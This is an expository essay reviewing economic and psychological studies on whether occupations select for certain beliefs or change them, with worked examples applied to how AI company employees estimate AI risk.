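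The increase after entry is 0.293 − 0.098 = 0.195, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. It is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the whole effect of working for oneself, and pay accounts for an unknown part of that effect. In the wheat experiment, money moved each side's forecasts by about 0.14. The two results measure different things, but neither effect looks large.

Selection was even weaker in the British data, at about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with 1.33 in the example of people joining an AI company. The main reason is that everyone in the example decided whether to join based on the belief being measured, while the British survey asked about personal finances in general. Someone might start a bakery because she is certain her town needs one, yet have ordinary expectations about her household budget. If researchers had asked future bakers about the prospects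 for bakeries, they would probably have found much stronger selection.

The answers also reflect household costs, not just business success. Self-employed people who said they were worse off blamed lower earnings in 41% of cases and higher outgoings in 35%. Dawson and colleagues think this probably makes them underestimate how much optimism changes when people become self-employed. Most of these businesses were also small. The definition of self-employment includes an accountant with an office above a shop, whose work has little in common with raising billions of dollars to build AI.

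### Is optimism a general trait?

If future entrepreneurs are optimists by nature, they should be hopeful about things that have nothing to do with business. Puri and Robinson (2005), in *Optimism and Economic Choice*, tested this with an American survey that asked people how long they expected to live. They define optimism as

(years a person expects to live) − (years that statistical tables predict),

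where the tables allow for age, sex, race, education and smoking. A man who expects to reach 85, when the tables predict 80, scores +5. People who thought the economy would improve over the next five years scored almost two years higher than those who did not, so the measure seems to capture more than beliefs about health.

Self-employed people were more optimistic than wage earners about how long they would live. *The Economic Psychology of Entrepreneurship and Family Business* (2013), a later article by Puri and Robinson using the same American survey, also found that entrepreneurs were more optimistic and enjoyed the non-financial side of work more. Owning a business gives people no direct financial reason to overestimate their lifespan, so pay is a less natural explanation here than it would be for an optimistic sales forecast. But Puri and Robinson compared different people at one time,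 so success in business might make people more hopeful about everything, or healthy people with good reason to expect a long life might be readier to start a company.

In *Curb Your Enthusiasm: Optimistic Entrepreneurs Earn Less*, a follow-up to the British research, De Meza, Dawson and colleagues (2019) found that married people who later divorced had been more optimistic about their finances than those who stayed married. They suggest that optimists also misjudge how well a marriage will work out. Heavy smokers were optimistic about their finances too, perhaps because they assume the worst will not happen to them.

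The American data don't fit this last idea. Puri and Robinson found that smokers were about six years more pessimistic about their lifespan than non-smokers, even though the tables already allowed for smoking. So smoking goes with optimism about money in Britain but pessimism about survival in America. The countries and methods differ, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that people who are optimistic about one subject will be optimistic about another.

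### Optimists earn less from their businesses

De Meza and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether optimism costs entrepreneurs money. They measured each person's average forecast error as an employee, leaving out the last year before any move into business ownership, and compared it with what the person earned later. They excluded freelancers and subcontractors, which left 618 future business owners and 7,367 people who remained employees.

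Optimism predicted who would start a business. An increase of one standard deviation in optimism raised the chance by 1.3 percentage points, about a fifth of the typical chance. Among business owners, the same increase predicted earnings £283 a month lower, or about 20% of the average. Owners with below-average optimism earned 32% more than those with above-average optimism, after adjusting for what they had earned as employees and for other differences.

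Selection explains this pattern well. Suppose everyone earns 100 in a job, and what people would actually earn from a business is spread evenly between 50 and 150. Realists start a business if they would earn more than 100, so half of them do, and they earn 125 on average. Optimists overestimate what they would earn by 20, so they start if the true figure is above 80. Seven in ten of them do, and they earn 115 on average. Optimists are as talented at business as realists, but their average is lower because it includes people who earn between 80 and 100 and should have kept their jobs.

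Among people who remained employees, optimists later earned slightly more, by £48 a month for each standard deviation of optimism. De Meza and colleagues attribute this to luck. An employee who expects a pay rise and narrowly misses it looks like an optimist that year, and her pay tends to recover afterwards. This makes the result for business owners more striking, since the same recovery should have raised their later earnings too.

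Optimists might instead earn less because they run their businesses badly. De Meza and colleagues argue that, if so, the most realistic owners should earn the most, and strong pessimists should also earn less because of their mistakes. But earnings fell steadily from the most pessimistic owners to the most optimistic. With only 618 future owners, however, the researchers could have missed a moderate curve in the relationship between optimism and earnings.

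These results strengthen the case for selection, because people made the hopeful forecasts before they owned anything that could bias them. They are less informative about whether AI founders have made a mistake. De Meza and colleagues cite evidence that owners of incorporated businesses earn more than they did as employees, while owners of unincorporated ones earn less. AI companies belong to the first group. And an optimist enters by mistake only if she overestimates the business by more than she overestimates her job. Dawson and colleagues point out that future entrepreneurs were also too hopeful about their finances as employees, so a simple comparison of owners with employees exaggerates how far optimism distorts the choice to start a business.

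Optimism should also affect how founders raise money. Suppose a company needs $1 million, and will be worth $5 million if it succeeds and $1 million if it fails. Investors think each outcome is equally likely, so they value the company at $3 million and ask for a third of the shares. A founder who puts the chance of success at 80% values it at $4.2 million, so giving up a third of the shares seems to cost her $1.4 million. A loan costs her $1 million, ignoring interest, because the company can repay it in either case. She therefore prefers the loan, while a founder who agreed with the investors would have no preference.

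De Meza and colleagues list this preference for debt among the implications of optimism, and note that the economists Augustin Landier and David Thesmar tested it in a 2009 article. Dawson and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that entrepreneurs overestimate how fast their sales and workforce will grow. A founder who only pretended to be confident would have no reason to prefer a loan, so a link between optimistic forecasts and borrowing would help to show that founders believe their forecasts, but not when they became confident.

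### Could starting a business be a sensible gamble?

Some economists see no error in this. Gustavo Manso argued in 2016 that people can rationally start businesses despite low average returns, because they can abandon the ones that fail. De Meza and colleagues list such experimentation as a possible reason for low earnings, along with owners hiding income from the tax authorities and having a taste for independence.

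Suppose that a job pays 100 a year, and that a business has a 20% chance of earning 200 a year and an 80% chance of earning 60. New owners earn 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 60 = 88 on average in the first year, and four in five of them are worse off than before. If they had to continue for ten years, they would lose 120 on average over that time. But they can find out after a year which kind of business they have, and go back to a job if it is the poor kind. Over ten years, the attempt is then worth

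0.2 × 10 × 100 − 0.8 × 1 × 40 = 168

more than staying in the job. Someone who surveyed new owners in their first year would think most of them foolish, although all of them had made a good bet.

The British data support two parts of this argument. Dawson and colleagues cite research in which 30% of people who became self-employed left within a year. They regard this as a possible sign of error, but we would also expect it if people were experimenting. Leaving also did not seem to make people worse off. Among people in their last year of self-employment, 39% reported a year later that they were better off, compared with 31% of those who continued and 33% of employees who had never left.

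The argument explains the forecasts much less well. The owners in the example know they will probably be worse off after a year, and would say so if asked. But in the British survey, only 11% of people about to become self-employed expected to be worse off in a year's time, and 28% were. Similarly, the third of American owners who gave themselves a 10 in 10 chance of success were not describing a gamble they could quit if it went badly.

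Manso's argument could explain some of the errors people make after they start. Suppose an owner has a 30% chance of gaining £30,000 next year and a 70% chance of losing £5,000. On average she gains £5,500, so she might reasonably say she expects to be better off. Seven times out of ten she would be wrong, and the three-point scale would record her as an optimist because it doesn't measure the size of the gain. If she answered with the most likely outcome instead, she would say "worse" and look like a pessimist. Nobody knows which way the owners in the survey understood the question.

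Low average earnings are poor evidence that entrepreneurs are too optimistic, since a well-informed person might accept them for the chance of a large success. Forecasts are better evidence. Future entrepreneurs made over-hopeful forecasts while they were still employees, often years before they left, and the chance of a large success doesn't explain this, because most of those forecasts were about a year in an ordinary job. Nor does it explain why the people who made the largest errors as employees went on to earn the least as owners. Dawson and colleagues found, by every method they tried, that some of the optimism was present before people started their businesses.

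## Does pay itself decide who takes the job?

The prospect of profit may have drawn the more hopeful British employees into business. Pay can make a workforce more optimistic without changing anyone's mind, by appealing more to optimistic applicants, so selection and pay overlap as explanations.

Pay affects who takes the job, because a different offer would have attracted different people. Any beliefs that pay induces in those who take it are part of the job's effect. When a company raises its pay, both selection and the job's effect can change, and they may move in opposite directions.

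The form of pay matters as well as the amount. A $300,000 salary is worth the same to an optimist and a doubter, but shares are worth more to the optimist.

### Options appeal to optimists

Many companies pay their staff partly in stock options. An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, usually the price on the day the company grants it. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $300 or nothing in four years. An option to buy it for $100 will then pay either $200 or nothing. If investors think the share has a one in three chance of reaching $300, granting 1,500 options costs the company about $100,000, ignoring interest. An applicant who thinks the chance is 60% values them at $180,000, and one who thinks it is 20% values them at $60,000. If the company offers these options instead of $100,000 of salary, its costs stay the same, but the optimist feels $80,000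 better off and the doubter feels $40,000 worse off.

*Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) examines whether this explains why some firms grant options well below the executive level. The practice is puzzling because options tie an employee's pay to the fortunes of a single firm, a risk most people dislike. To make up for this, options must benefit the firm in some way. They might make employees work harder, attract optimists, or discourage people from leaving before the options vest.

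To test the first possibility, Oyer and Schaefer assumed that firms had chosen the size of their grants sensibly, and calculated how much extra work the options must be producing. At one small firm, a middle manager with a salary of $38,000 held options on about 0.015% of the company. To make sense as an incentive, the options had to lead her to produce an extra $10,200 a year through effort that cost her only $2.60, while exposing her to risk that cost her $4,600. At a firm with more than 10,000 employees, the figures were $63,500 of extra output, about two cents' worth of effort and $22,600 of risk. Such a firm could surely get the extra work more cheaply, for example by asking a supervisor to reward it.

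If firms grant options to motivate people, options should also be rarer at firms with volatile share prices, where employees bear more risk for the same incentive. Oyer and Schaefer found the reverse in a random sample of public companies. A firm whose monthly volatility was 10 percentage points higher than another's was 13 percentage points more likely to grant options widely. This is weaker evidence than the calculation, because effort may be more valuable at risky firms and nobody could measure that.

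The idea that options attract optimists fits the data better. A somewhat risk-averse manager who expected his firm's shares to rise by 10% a year would have preferred cash at three of the four firms that Oyer and Schaefer describe in detail. If he expected 25%, he would have preferred the options at 205 of the 216 firms they studied. The average return on these firms' shares in 1999 was well above 25%, which makes that expectation less extravagant than it sounds.

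An optimist could take cash and buy shares himself, so the firm needs another reason to put options in the contract. Oyer and Schaefer suggest that optimists may be more productive, and that options offer a small tax advantage. They also found that the data fit the third explanation, retention. Share prices tend to rise when rival firms are hiring, so unvested options become more valuable when employees are most tempted to leave. They could not determine how much each explanation contributes, and doubt that either is enough on its own.

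A common alternative explanation is that young firms pay in options because they are short of cash. An early version of a 2007 study of employee sentiment and options, by the economists Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter, casts doubt on this. Oyer and Schaefer cite its finding that grants to ordinary employees were larger at firms with plenty of cash and were unrelated to debt or financial distress. Even when a firm does need money, employees are a cheaper source than investors only if they are more optimistic than investors about the firm, so the cash explanation also relies on optimistic employees.

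None of these researchers asked employees what they believed. Oyer and Schaefer inferred optimism from the size of the grants, and the optimism they studied was about share prices, which is closest to optimism about AI's capabilities. Their results give a reason to expect that people who take a large part of their pay in an AI company's shares will already be confident about its commercial future when they start. They give much less reason to expect these people to be complacent about the risk of catastrophe.

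### Higher wages for work that people think is wrong

Salaries can also affect who joins if some applicants have moral reservations about the work. In 1776, Adam Smith argued that opera singers and dancers were highly paid because few people would enter a profession the public looked down on unless the reward was large.

In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) found a similar pattern in modern Switzerland. They asked people to rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with wages. After adjustment for differences between workers and jobs, industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more, depending on the choice of industries and raters. But industries such as weapons and tobacco could differ from others in unmeasured ways, so the researchers also created labour markets in the laboratory.

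In the first experiment, 240 participants began with a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, possibly at the expense of another player and a donation to UNICEF. About 28% lied for gain. Participants then competed over 15 rounds for jobs advising a client which of ten options to choose, by stating the lowest wage they would accept. In some markets the advice was honest, but in others the worker had to claim that the best choice was the one option that would earn the client nothing and take a child's malaria treatment out of the UNICEF donation.

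Participants who had lied in the game applied for the dishonest job 91% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone else. When the advice was honest, the two groups behaved alike. Wages for honest work settled near 2.90 francs, and dishonest work paid 2.58 francs more on average. This premium did not shrink with experience, although people who refused the work could see others earning high wages from it round after round.

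People who refused the harmful job might have hoped that it would go undone. Schneider and colleagues removed this possibility in a second experiment, with 354 participants, by having computerised workers fill any job that people turned down. The harmful job now included moving donations from a gun safety group to the National Rifle Association, and whoever took it could pay a small sum to move less. Someone who cared only about consequences should have wanted to take the job and limit the damage. Yet people who had not lied for gain in the opening game still applied less often than those who had (79% against 97%), and employers still had to pay a premium. Those who had not lied seem to have disliked taking part, regardless of how it affected the outcome.

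This result is relevant to AI companies, because an engineer who turns down a job there can expect somebody else to take it. If she cared only about consequences, her estimate of the danger might hardly affect her decision. The experiment suggests that many people would still want extra pay or refuse the job.

However, every participant knew exactly what harm the job would do, and they differed in how much they minded. The experiments therefore show sorting by conscience, whereas builders and outsiders also disagree about the facts. The harmful job drew the least scrupulous workers, yet they paid to reduce the harm 17 percentage points more often than people in a comparable beneficial job paid to increase the good. Their higher wages may partly explain this, and some may have wanted to ease their consciences. The researchers had predicted the opposite and offer these explanations cautiously.

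### What higher pay does to the joining example

The joining example, in which the evidence supports a 10% risk and people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, can show how sorting by belief would work. Suppose that everyone dislikes contributing to the danger equally, and wants an extra $20,000 a year for each percentage point of risk she perceives. She accepts the job if

extra pay ≥ $20,000 × perceived risk in percentage points.

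An extra $100,000 then attracts everyone who puts the risk at 5% or less, as in the original example. Other amounts change both the size of the pool and its average opinion, calculated in log-odds:

| Extra pay | Highest risk people accept | Share willing to join | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 3% | 10% | 1.9% |
| $100,000 | 5% | 23% | 2.9% |
| $160,000 | 8% | 40% | 4.1% |

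If pay affects only who takes the job, higher pay makes the workforce less optimistic. The best-paid workforce includes everyone who would have come for less, plus people who put the risk between 5% and 8%, with an average estimate of 6.4%. If pay also influences what people believe, that influence makes them more optimistic, because people with a larger stake have a stronger motive to think the work is safe. If critics are right that AI salaries corrupt judgement, those salaries may also be bringing in people who are more worried and would have turned down a lower offer.

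The two effects could cancel out. Raising the highest acceptable risk from 5% to 8% adds 0.37 to the workforce's average log-odds. If the extra money also lowered each employee's log-odds by 0.37, surveys would find an average of 2.9% both before and after the pay rise. Researchers might conclude that pay has no influence on beliefs, even though it changed both who took the job and what they believed. A shift of 0.37 is within the range found in the experiments on motivated reasoning. It is nearly three times the shift that money produced in the wheat experiment, but slightly less than the largest shift among the forensic experts.

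Researchers could avoid this mistake by looking separately at employees who joined before the pay rise. Their estimates should fall only if pay changes beliefs.

The calculation assumes that the company hires at random from those willing to join, and that an attractive offer does not change applicants' estimates of the risk before they accept. Most importantly, it assumes that higher pay can persuade people to join despite a gloomier view of the risk. This is plausible for cash and for people whom the danger puts off, but there are exceptions.

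Equity is an exception because someone who doubts that the company will succeed sees little value in getting more of its shares. Optimism about capabilities therefore makes this kind of pay more attractive instead of replacing it. A company that raises pay by granting more shares could attract people who are both more optimistic about capabilities and more worried about safety.

People who join to make AI safer are another exception, because they see the danger as a reason to take the job. They may accept a modest salary. If they make up most of the staff, raising pay could attract colleagues who are less worried and lower the average estimate of the danger.

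People also differ in how much they mind risk, as the Swiss experiments showed. Suppose that half of all potential applicants want only $5,000 for each percentage point of risk. For $100,000 of extra pay, they will accept a risk of up to 20%, while the others still stop at 5%. The less concerned half then makes up 78% of those willing to join, and the average estimate in the willing group is 5.9%, twice the original figure. Staff who care little about the danger could therefore give higher estimates of it than conscientious optimists at another company.

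### Separating the two effects at Safelite

Economists have separated these two effects of pay more successfully when studying how much people produce. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windows. During 1994 and 1995, Safelite switched its installers from hourly pay to about $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. This could raise output by making people work harder or by attracting and keeping faster workers.

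Lazear first compared all the workers on the new scheme with all those on the old one, allowing for the month and year. The logarithm of output was 0.36 higher under the new scheme. He describes this as a 36% gain, although a log difference of 0.36 is about 43%. To measure the scheme's effect on individuals, he then compared each worker only with himself, before and after the change. The difference fell to 0.20, so about five-ninths of the gain came from the same people producing more.

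Most of the 0.16 that remains after subtracting the effect on individuals probably reflects changes in who worked there. After the switch, the most productive installers became less likely to leave relative to the least productive. But if managers had moved their best workers to the new scheme first, that would also have contributed to the 0.16.

The field experiment *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* supports the smaller figure. It recorded the daily output of workers at a tree-planting firm under piece rates and under fixed wages, and found that piece rates raised productivity by 20%. But because it studied only the firm's existing workers, it cannot show whom piece rates would attract.

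The division between changing what people do and changing who works there can also be very different for another outcome. Paid sick leave at Safelite fell by almost 60% after the change in pay, but Lazear found almost no effect when he compared the same workers before and after it. The fall came almost entirely from turnover, because people who took a lot of sick leave had left and the company had hired people who took less. Output rose mainly because workers changed what they did. We therefore can't assume that the effect of pay on beliefs about AI divides in any particular way, or that it divides the same way for beliefs about capabilities and beliefs about safety.

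To apply Lazear's method to beliefs, researchers would survey the same employees regularly and see how their answers changed when their pay did. News about AI would also change their answers, just as seasonal demand for glass changed installers' output at Safelite. Safelite happened to phase in its new pay scheme over about 18 months, so researchers could use the installers still on hourly wages to measure how much output was changing for other reasons. An AI company that changed pay one office at a time would allow the same comparison.

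### Randomising the offer and the pay separately

A better design randomises both the offer people see and the terms they end up with. The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman used it to study loans in South Africa. A lender sent people offers at randomly chosen interest rates, then surprised a random selection of those who accepted with a lower rate. Comparing borrowers who accepted different offers but ended up with the same rate shows the effect of selection, while comparing those who accepted the same offer but ended up with different rates shows the effect of the rate itself. Clare Leaver and colleagues adapted the method to teacher recruitment in Rwanda, randomising first the type of contract advertised to applicants and later the type under which recruits worked.

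To study beliefs about AI, a company could advertise similar jobs at two salaries, choosing at random which one to advertise in each city. It would then raise the pay of a random half of the people who accepted the lower salary to the higher one, so nobody would earn less than advertised. A year later, researchers would ask all the recruits, including any who had left, to estimate the risk from AI.

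Suppose that the lower salary attracts people who put the risk below 5% and the higher one people who put it below 8%. Suppose also that earning the higher salary lowers a person's log-odds by 0.2 compared with earning the lower one. The results would be:

| Salary advertised | Salary received | Average estimate after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | 2.9% |
| Lower | Higher | 2.4% |
| Higher | Higher | 3.4% |

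Recruits who answered the lower advertisement are alike on average whether or not they received the raise, so the raise caused the fall from 2.9% to 2.4%. Those who received it earn the same as recruits who answered the higher advertisement, so the difference between 2.4% and 3.4% is due to selection. An ordinary survey would compare people who were offered and paid the lower salary (2.9%) with people who were offered and paid the higher one (3.4%). That comparison would suggest that earning more makes people more worried about AI, when in this example it makes them less worried.

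If estimates varied only as much as the joining example implies, the experiment would need about 90 recruits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 2.9% to 2.4%. Real answers would vary more, and detecting an effect as small as the one in the wheat experiment would require at least 200 in each group. Recruits would also need to trust that their employer could not see their answers.

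Employees who get a surprise raise might think better of the company, including its attitude to safety, out of gratitude rather than because of their financial stake in it. To separate these effects, the company could give every recruit a bonus of the same value, choosing at random who received it in cash and who received it in shares that could not be sold for several years. Both groups would have the same reason to be grateful, but only the group with shares would have a larger stake in the company's success. Researchers should also record recruits' beliefs before they learn of the bonus, and ask separately about AI capabilities, safety and the company.

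## What have studies of other professions found?

Until an AI company runs an experiment of that kind, the closest evidence comes from other occupations. Researchers have studied economics students, soldiers, teachers and stock analysts to find out whether each occupation attracts a certain kind of person or makes people that way, though these groups differ from AI builders in many ways. Much of what set the students and soldiers apart from other people was there before they entered, but teaching clearly changed what teachers believed about their own work. Most of these studies had nothing to do with pay, so they are better evidence about selection and the effects of the job as a whole than about the effects of money.

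### Donations by economics students

Economic models usually assume that people pursue their own interests, and economics students often behave more selfishly than other students in laboratory games. Selfish people may be more likely to choose economics, or studying it may make students more selfish, which researchers call indoctrination.

Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, tested both possibilities with real donations. Every semester, the University of Zurich asked students renewing their registration whether they wanted to give 7 Swiss francs to a fund for student loans and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. Across 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students, economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students.

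Students first make this decision before they have attended a lecture, so university teaching can't explain the gap among new students:

| Stage of study | Economics students who gave | Other students who gave | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New students | 68.0% | 72.8% | 5 |
| Basic stage, including new students | 67.2% | 71.1% | 4 |
| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% | 14 |
| Doctorate | 61.3% | 60.6% | −1 |

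Doctoral students in economics gave about as often as doctoral students in other subjects, even though they have had the most teaching. This is some evidence against indoctrination, which the much wider gap in the main stage seems to suggest.

Selection during the degree explains part of the widening. After about two years, students take an exam, and those who pass choose between economics proper and business. In the main stage, business students gave 54% of the time and economics students 66%. Frey and Meier (2005), in *Selfish and Indoctrinated Economists?*, looked up how such students had behaved before they chose. About 73% of the future economics students had given, compared with 61% of the future business students. Both groups were taking the same degree at the time, so less generous students seem to have been more likely to choose business.

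Frey and Meier also compared each student's decisions only with that student's other decisions, as Lazear did with Safelite's installers. They found no significant evidence that entering the main stage made economics or business students less generous. This method leaves out students who always gave the same answer, so it used only 31% of the decisions. Students may also fill in a familiar form out of habit, so their donations could be slow to reflect a change in their values.

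Students registering for classes at the University of Washington could give $3 to each of two campaign groups. In a typical quarter, about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. The other group lobbied on tuition fees and student aid, and 10% of economics majors gave to it, compared with almost 15% of other arts and sciences majors. These figures come from a newspaper article by the economist Yoram Bauman, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias.

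In *Selection or indoctrination*, Bauman and Rose (2011) concluded that economics majors donated less because of selection, and that economics classes had not changed them. But the classes did reduce giving among students majoring in something else. The data showed when each of 8,743 anonymous students took economics classes and when they donated, according to Bauman's website, Stand-Up Economist.

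Perhaps the majors already thought like economists when they arrived, so the classes changed their views little. If the same is true at AI companies, the job would most influence people who joined without strong views about AI, such as lawyers and recruiters. An engineer who has expected superhuman AI since school has less room to become more optimistic. A survey of only technical staff could therefore miss much of the job's effect.

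The Washington donations are an imperfect measure of generosity, however. A student who learned in class to doubt that lobbying would make university cheaper might stop giving to the lobbyists without becoming more selfish.

### Values and beliefs

Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2021), in *Economics Students*, measured values and beliefs separately. In early 2010, they surveyed 600 students at the University of Granada, including 204 who studied economics or business. They measured compassion by asking students how much they agreed with a statement about worrying that other people had less money, and not about how much they had themselves. They measured beliefs about human nature by asking whether higher unemployment benefits would make fewer people willing to work.

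Espín and colleagues found that economics students were already less compassionate than other students in their first year, and the difference was no larger among older students. First-year students in economics and other subjects gave similar answers about unemployment benefits, but among older students, those in economics were much more likely to say that benefits discourage work. The researchers conclude that economics attracts people with particular values and then changes their beliefs about other people.

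The evidence for the change in beliefs is fairly weak. The survey compared first-year students with different people in later years, so some students who disagreed with what they were taught may have switched subjects. Only about 60 of the economics students were in their first year. After adjustment for age, sex and income, the gap widened partly because economics students agreed more and partly because other students agreed less, but neither change was significant at the 5% level. Introductory courses at Granada also taught that benefits discourage work, so the students may simply have learned the material. Espín and colleagues note that more advanced research gives a more complicated answer.

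A study at the University of Massachusetts Amherst followed the same students over time. Girardi (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, explains that he and his colleagues surveyed 207 students at the beginning and end of a semester. Some were taking intermediate microeconomics, the course that relies most heavily on the assumption of self-interest, and others were taking nutrition. The students played games for real money, guessed how other players would behave and answered questions about policy. The estimated effect of the economics course is

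(change among economics students) − (change among nutrition students).

The subtraction removes any differences that existed at the start, along with anything that affected both groups during the semester.

At the start of the semester, the economics students had a much more favourable opinion of markets than the nutrition students, and were slightly more right-wing and slightly less generous. Over the semester, both groups' answers changed by about the same amount. The one possible exception was that the economics students became less opposed to a statement supporting very restrictive immigration policy, which neither side of the debate had predicted.

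The economics students held their opinions about markets before the course started, which doesn't fit a simple rule that people bring their values with them and learn their beliefs later. But students on an intermediate course have usually taken an introductory one, so earlier teaching may have produced part of what looks like selection. A researcher who first surveyed AI engineers when they moved between AI companies would face the same problem.

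A lesson may have more influence when it bears directly on a decision. Frey and Meier cite a Canadian experiment, run during an election campaign, in which students heard a 10- to 12-minute introduction to an economic model of voting. It lowered their turnout by 7 percentage points. In the model, voting takes time and effort but rarely changes the result, so students could apply the lesson immediately.

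In *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) studied whether professors change their students' politics. They used transcripts from a large American public university and largely accidental variation in when instructors taught a course. Students tended to choose instructors who shared their politics, but the instructors' politics had no detectable effect on theirs. Students became more liberal during college whatever they studied, and critics could easily have blamed the professors for that change.

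### German soldiers

Research on soldiers shows how misleading such general changes can be. Germany used to require young men to do either military or civilian service, which lasted nine months in the early 2000s. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) measured young men's personalities while they were still at school and again after their service.

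*Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2015) found that men who later joined the army were already less agreeable, meaning less warm and cooperative, than those who chose civilian service. The difference was 0.29 standard deviations. The future soldiers were also slightly less anxious and less open to new experiences.

To estimate the effect of the army, Jackson and colleagues matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians whose personalities had been similar before service. Over the next two years, agreeableness rose by 0.21 standard deviations among the soldiers and 0.32 among the civilians, according to *Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012). The army therefore seems to have left agreeableness about 0.11 lower than civilian service would have. By this rough calculation, selection accounts for the other 0.29 of the 0.40 total difference between soldiers and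 civilians, or nearly three quarters.

Most men become more agreeable at that age, and the soldiers did so more slowly than the civilians. Without the civilians for comparison, Jackson and colleagues might have concluded that the army makes men more agreeable. People at an AI company could make the same mistake. Suppose that alarming news would have raised an engineer's estimate of the risk from 5% to 15% if she had worked elsewhere, but raises it only to 10% because of her job. She and her colleagues would see that her estimate had doubled, and might reasonably deny that the job had made her complacent.

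The army's effect was small but seemed to last. The Association for Psychological Science's *Does The Military Make The Man* reports that the former soldiers were still less agreeable four years later, when many were at university or working. But matching could not remove differences that Jackson and colleagues had not measured. Civilian service may also have made men more agreeable, in which case the army might have had no effect.

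Schult and Sparfeldt found the same selection in a second German sample, but not the same effect of service. They compared 55 soldiers with 74 men in civilian service, using surveys from 2005 and 2009. The future soldiers began 0.33 standard deviations less agreeable than the civilians. On a seven-point scale, the soldiers' average agreeableness then rose from 5.08 to 5.17, while the civilians' fell from 5.38 to 5.20. These changes run opposite to the earlier result, although chance could explain them.

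The smaller study doesn't refute the larger one, because it had too few people to reliably detect the effect that Jackson and colleagues reported. With groups of 55 and 74, a standard test reliably detects only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is over four times that effect. Two samples therefore support selection, but the evidence that the army changes personality comes mainly from one.

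### Teachers just above and below a cutoff

Studies that match people on their measured traits can always miss differences that weren't measured. Teach For America, which places graduates in schools in poor areas for two years, allows a better comparison. Since 2007, it has scored its finalists and used a cutoff that neither applicants nor interviewers know. Applicants who score just above the cutoff are more likely to become teachers than similar applicants who score just below it.

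Mo and Conn (2018), in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, surveyed people who had applied to start between 2007 and 2015. Their main analysis covers the applicants up to 2013, who had all had time to finish their two years. The cutoff did not decide everything, because some people above it turned down their place and some below it got in. The effect of teaching is therefore

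(jump in agreement at the cutoff) ÷ (jump in the share who taught).

If applicants just above the cutoff are 30 percentage points more likely to teach than those just below it, and their average agreement with a statement is 3.3 points higher, the estimated effect of teaching is 3.3 ÷ 0.30 = 11 points.

Conn, Lovison and Mo (2020), in *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education*, used this method to estimate what the teachers would have believed if they had not taught. The figures show average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100:

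| Statement | Teachers | Comparable applicants who did not teach |
|---|---|---|
| All American children can attain an excellent education | 77 | 66 |
| Teachers who try hard can get through to difficult students | 64 | 56 |
| Teachers can do very little to help most students in poor areas achieve | 20 | 27 |
| Poor students have low motivation to learn | 25 | 35 |
| Systemic injustices perpetuate inequality | 86 | 78 |

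Teaching made people more optimistic about what teachers can achieve, even though they worked in some of the country's most difficult schools. It also gave them a gloomier view of American society. People who join AI companies to reduce the danger might change in a similar way, coming to see the problem as larger than they had thought while growing more confident that their own work can solve it.

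These changes are hard to attribute to pay. Mo and Conn found no meaningful difference in household income between the two groups at the time of the survey. Teaching also gave people no financial stake, such as shares, in every child getting an excellent education. Former teachers had spent two years with their pupils and with colleagues who had chosen the same work, and had joined an alumni network, any of which could have changed their views. Some of the optimism may also have been justified, since the teachers had seen what their pupils could do.

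Teaching reduced their support for charter schools by 12 points and for private school vouchers by 11, although critics associate the programme with both policies. It made no clear difference to their views on teachers' unions or performance pay. Loyalty to the reforms linked with the programme therefore can't fully explain how the job changed their opinions.

Being chosen might itself have made applicants more hopeful, or rejection might have made them less so. Conn and colleagues checked this by estimating the effect of admission instead of teaching. They found smaller effects, but the calculation nearly guarantees this. In the earlier analysis by Mo and Conn, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of admission by 28.7 points and the chance of teaching by 24.9. Dividing the same change in opinion by the larger number gives a smaller effect, so an estimate of 11 points for teaching would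 become about 9.5 for admission, whatever the real cause.

Their other check, which is more informative, compared applicants who were offered a place and taught with those who were offered one and declined. The two groups differed on 15 of the 19 questions, mostly in the expected direction. Disappointment at being rejected can't explain these differences, because everyone in the comparison had been offered a place. Selection could explain some of them, since people who turn down a place may already have had doubts.

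Only 21% of the applicants completed the survey, including 27% of those who had taught and 18% of those who had not. However, Mo and Conn found no significant jump at the cutoff in response rates or in any of 13 background characteristics. An earlier survey supports the main result. *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) also used the cutoff and found that teaching made people more optimistic about the prospects of poor children.

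The method can't show how much selection there was. Everyone in the study had applied to Teach For America and reached the final round, so they may all have been more hopeful about education than other graduates. To compare selection with the effect of teaching, researchers would also have needed to survey people who never applied.

### Stock analysts who stop covering bad companies

Stock analysts forecast companies' profits and recommend whether to buy their shares. Their published opinions tend to be too favourable, and they have financial reasons to make them so. But McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, showed that selection also contributes, because analysts choose which companies to cover. According to Stanford University's summary of the research, analysts tend to start covering a company when their information about it is favourable and stop when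 it is unfavourable. Their last published report therefore rarely includes the bad news.

Suppose five analysts expect a company to earn $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 per share, and the correct figure is $3, which is also their average. If the two most pessimistic analysts stop covering the company, the average published forecast rises to $4, although nobody has lied or changed their mind.

Analysts were also enthusiastic partly because they had chosen better companies. McNichols and O'Brien found that companies analysts had just started covering earned a higher return on shareholders' money than those they already covered. Companies they had dropped earned less, and companies that no analyst in the sample covered earned less still.

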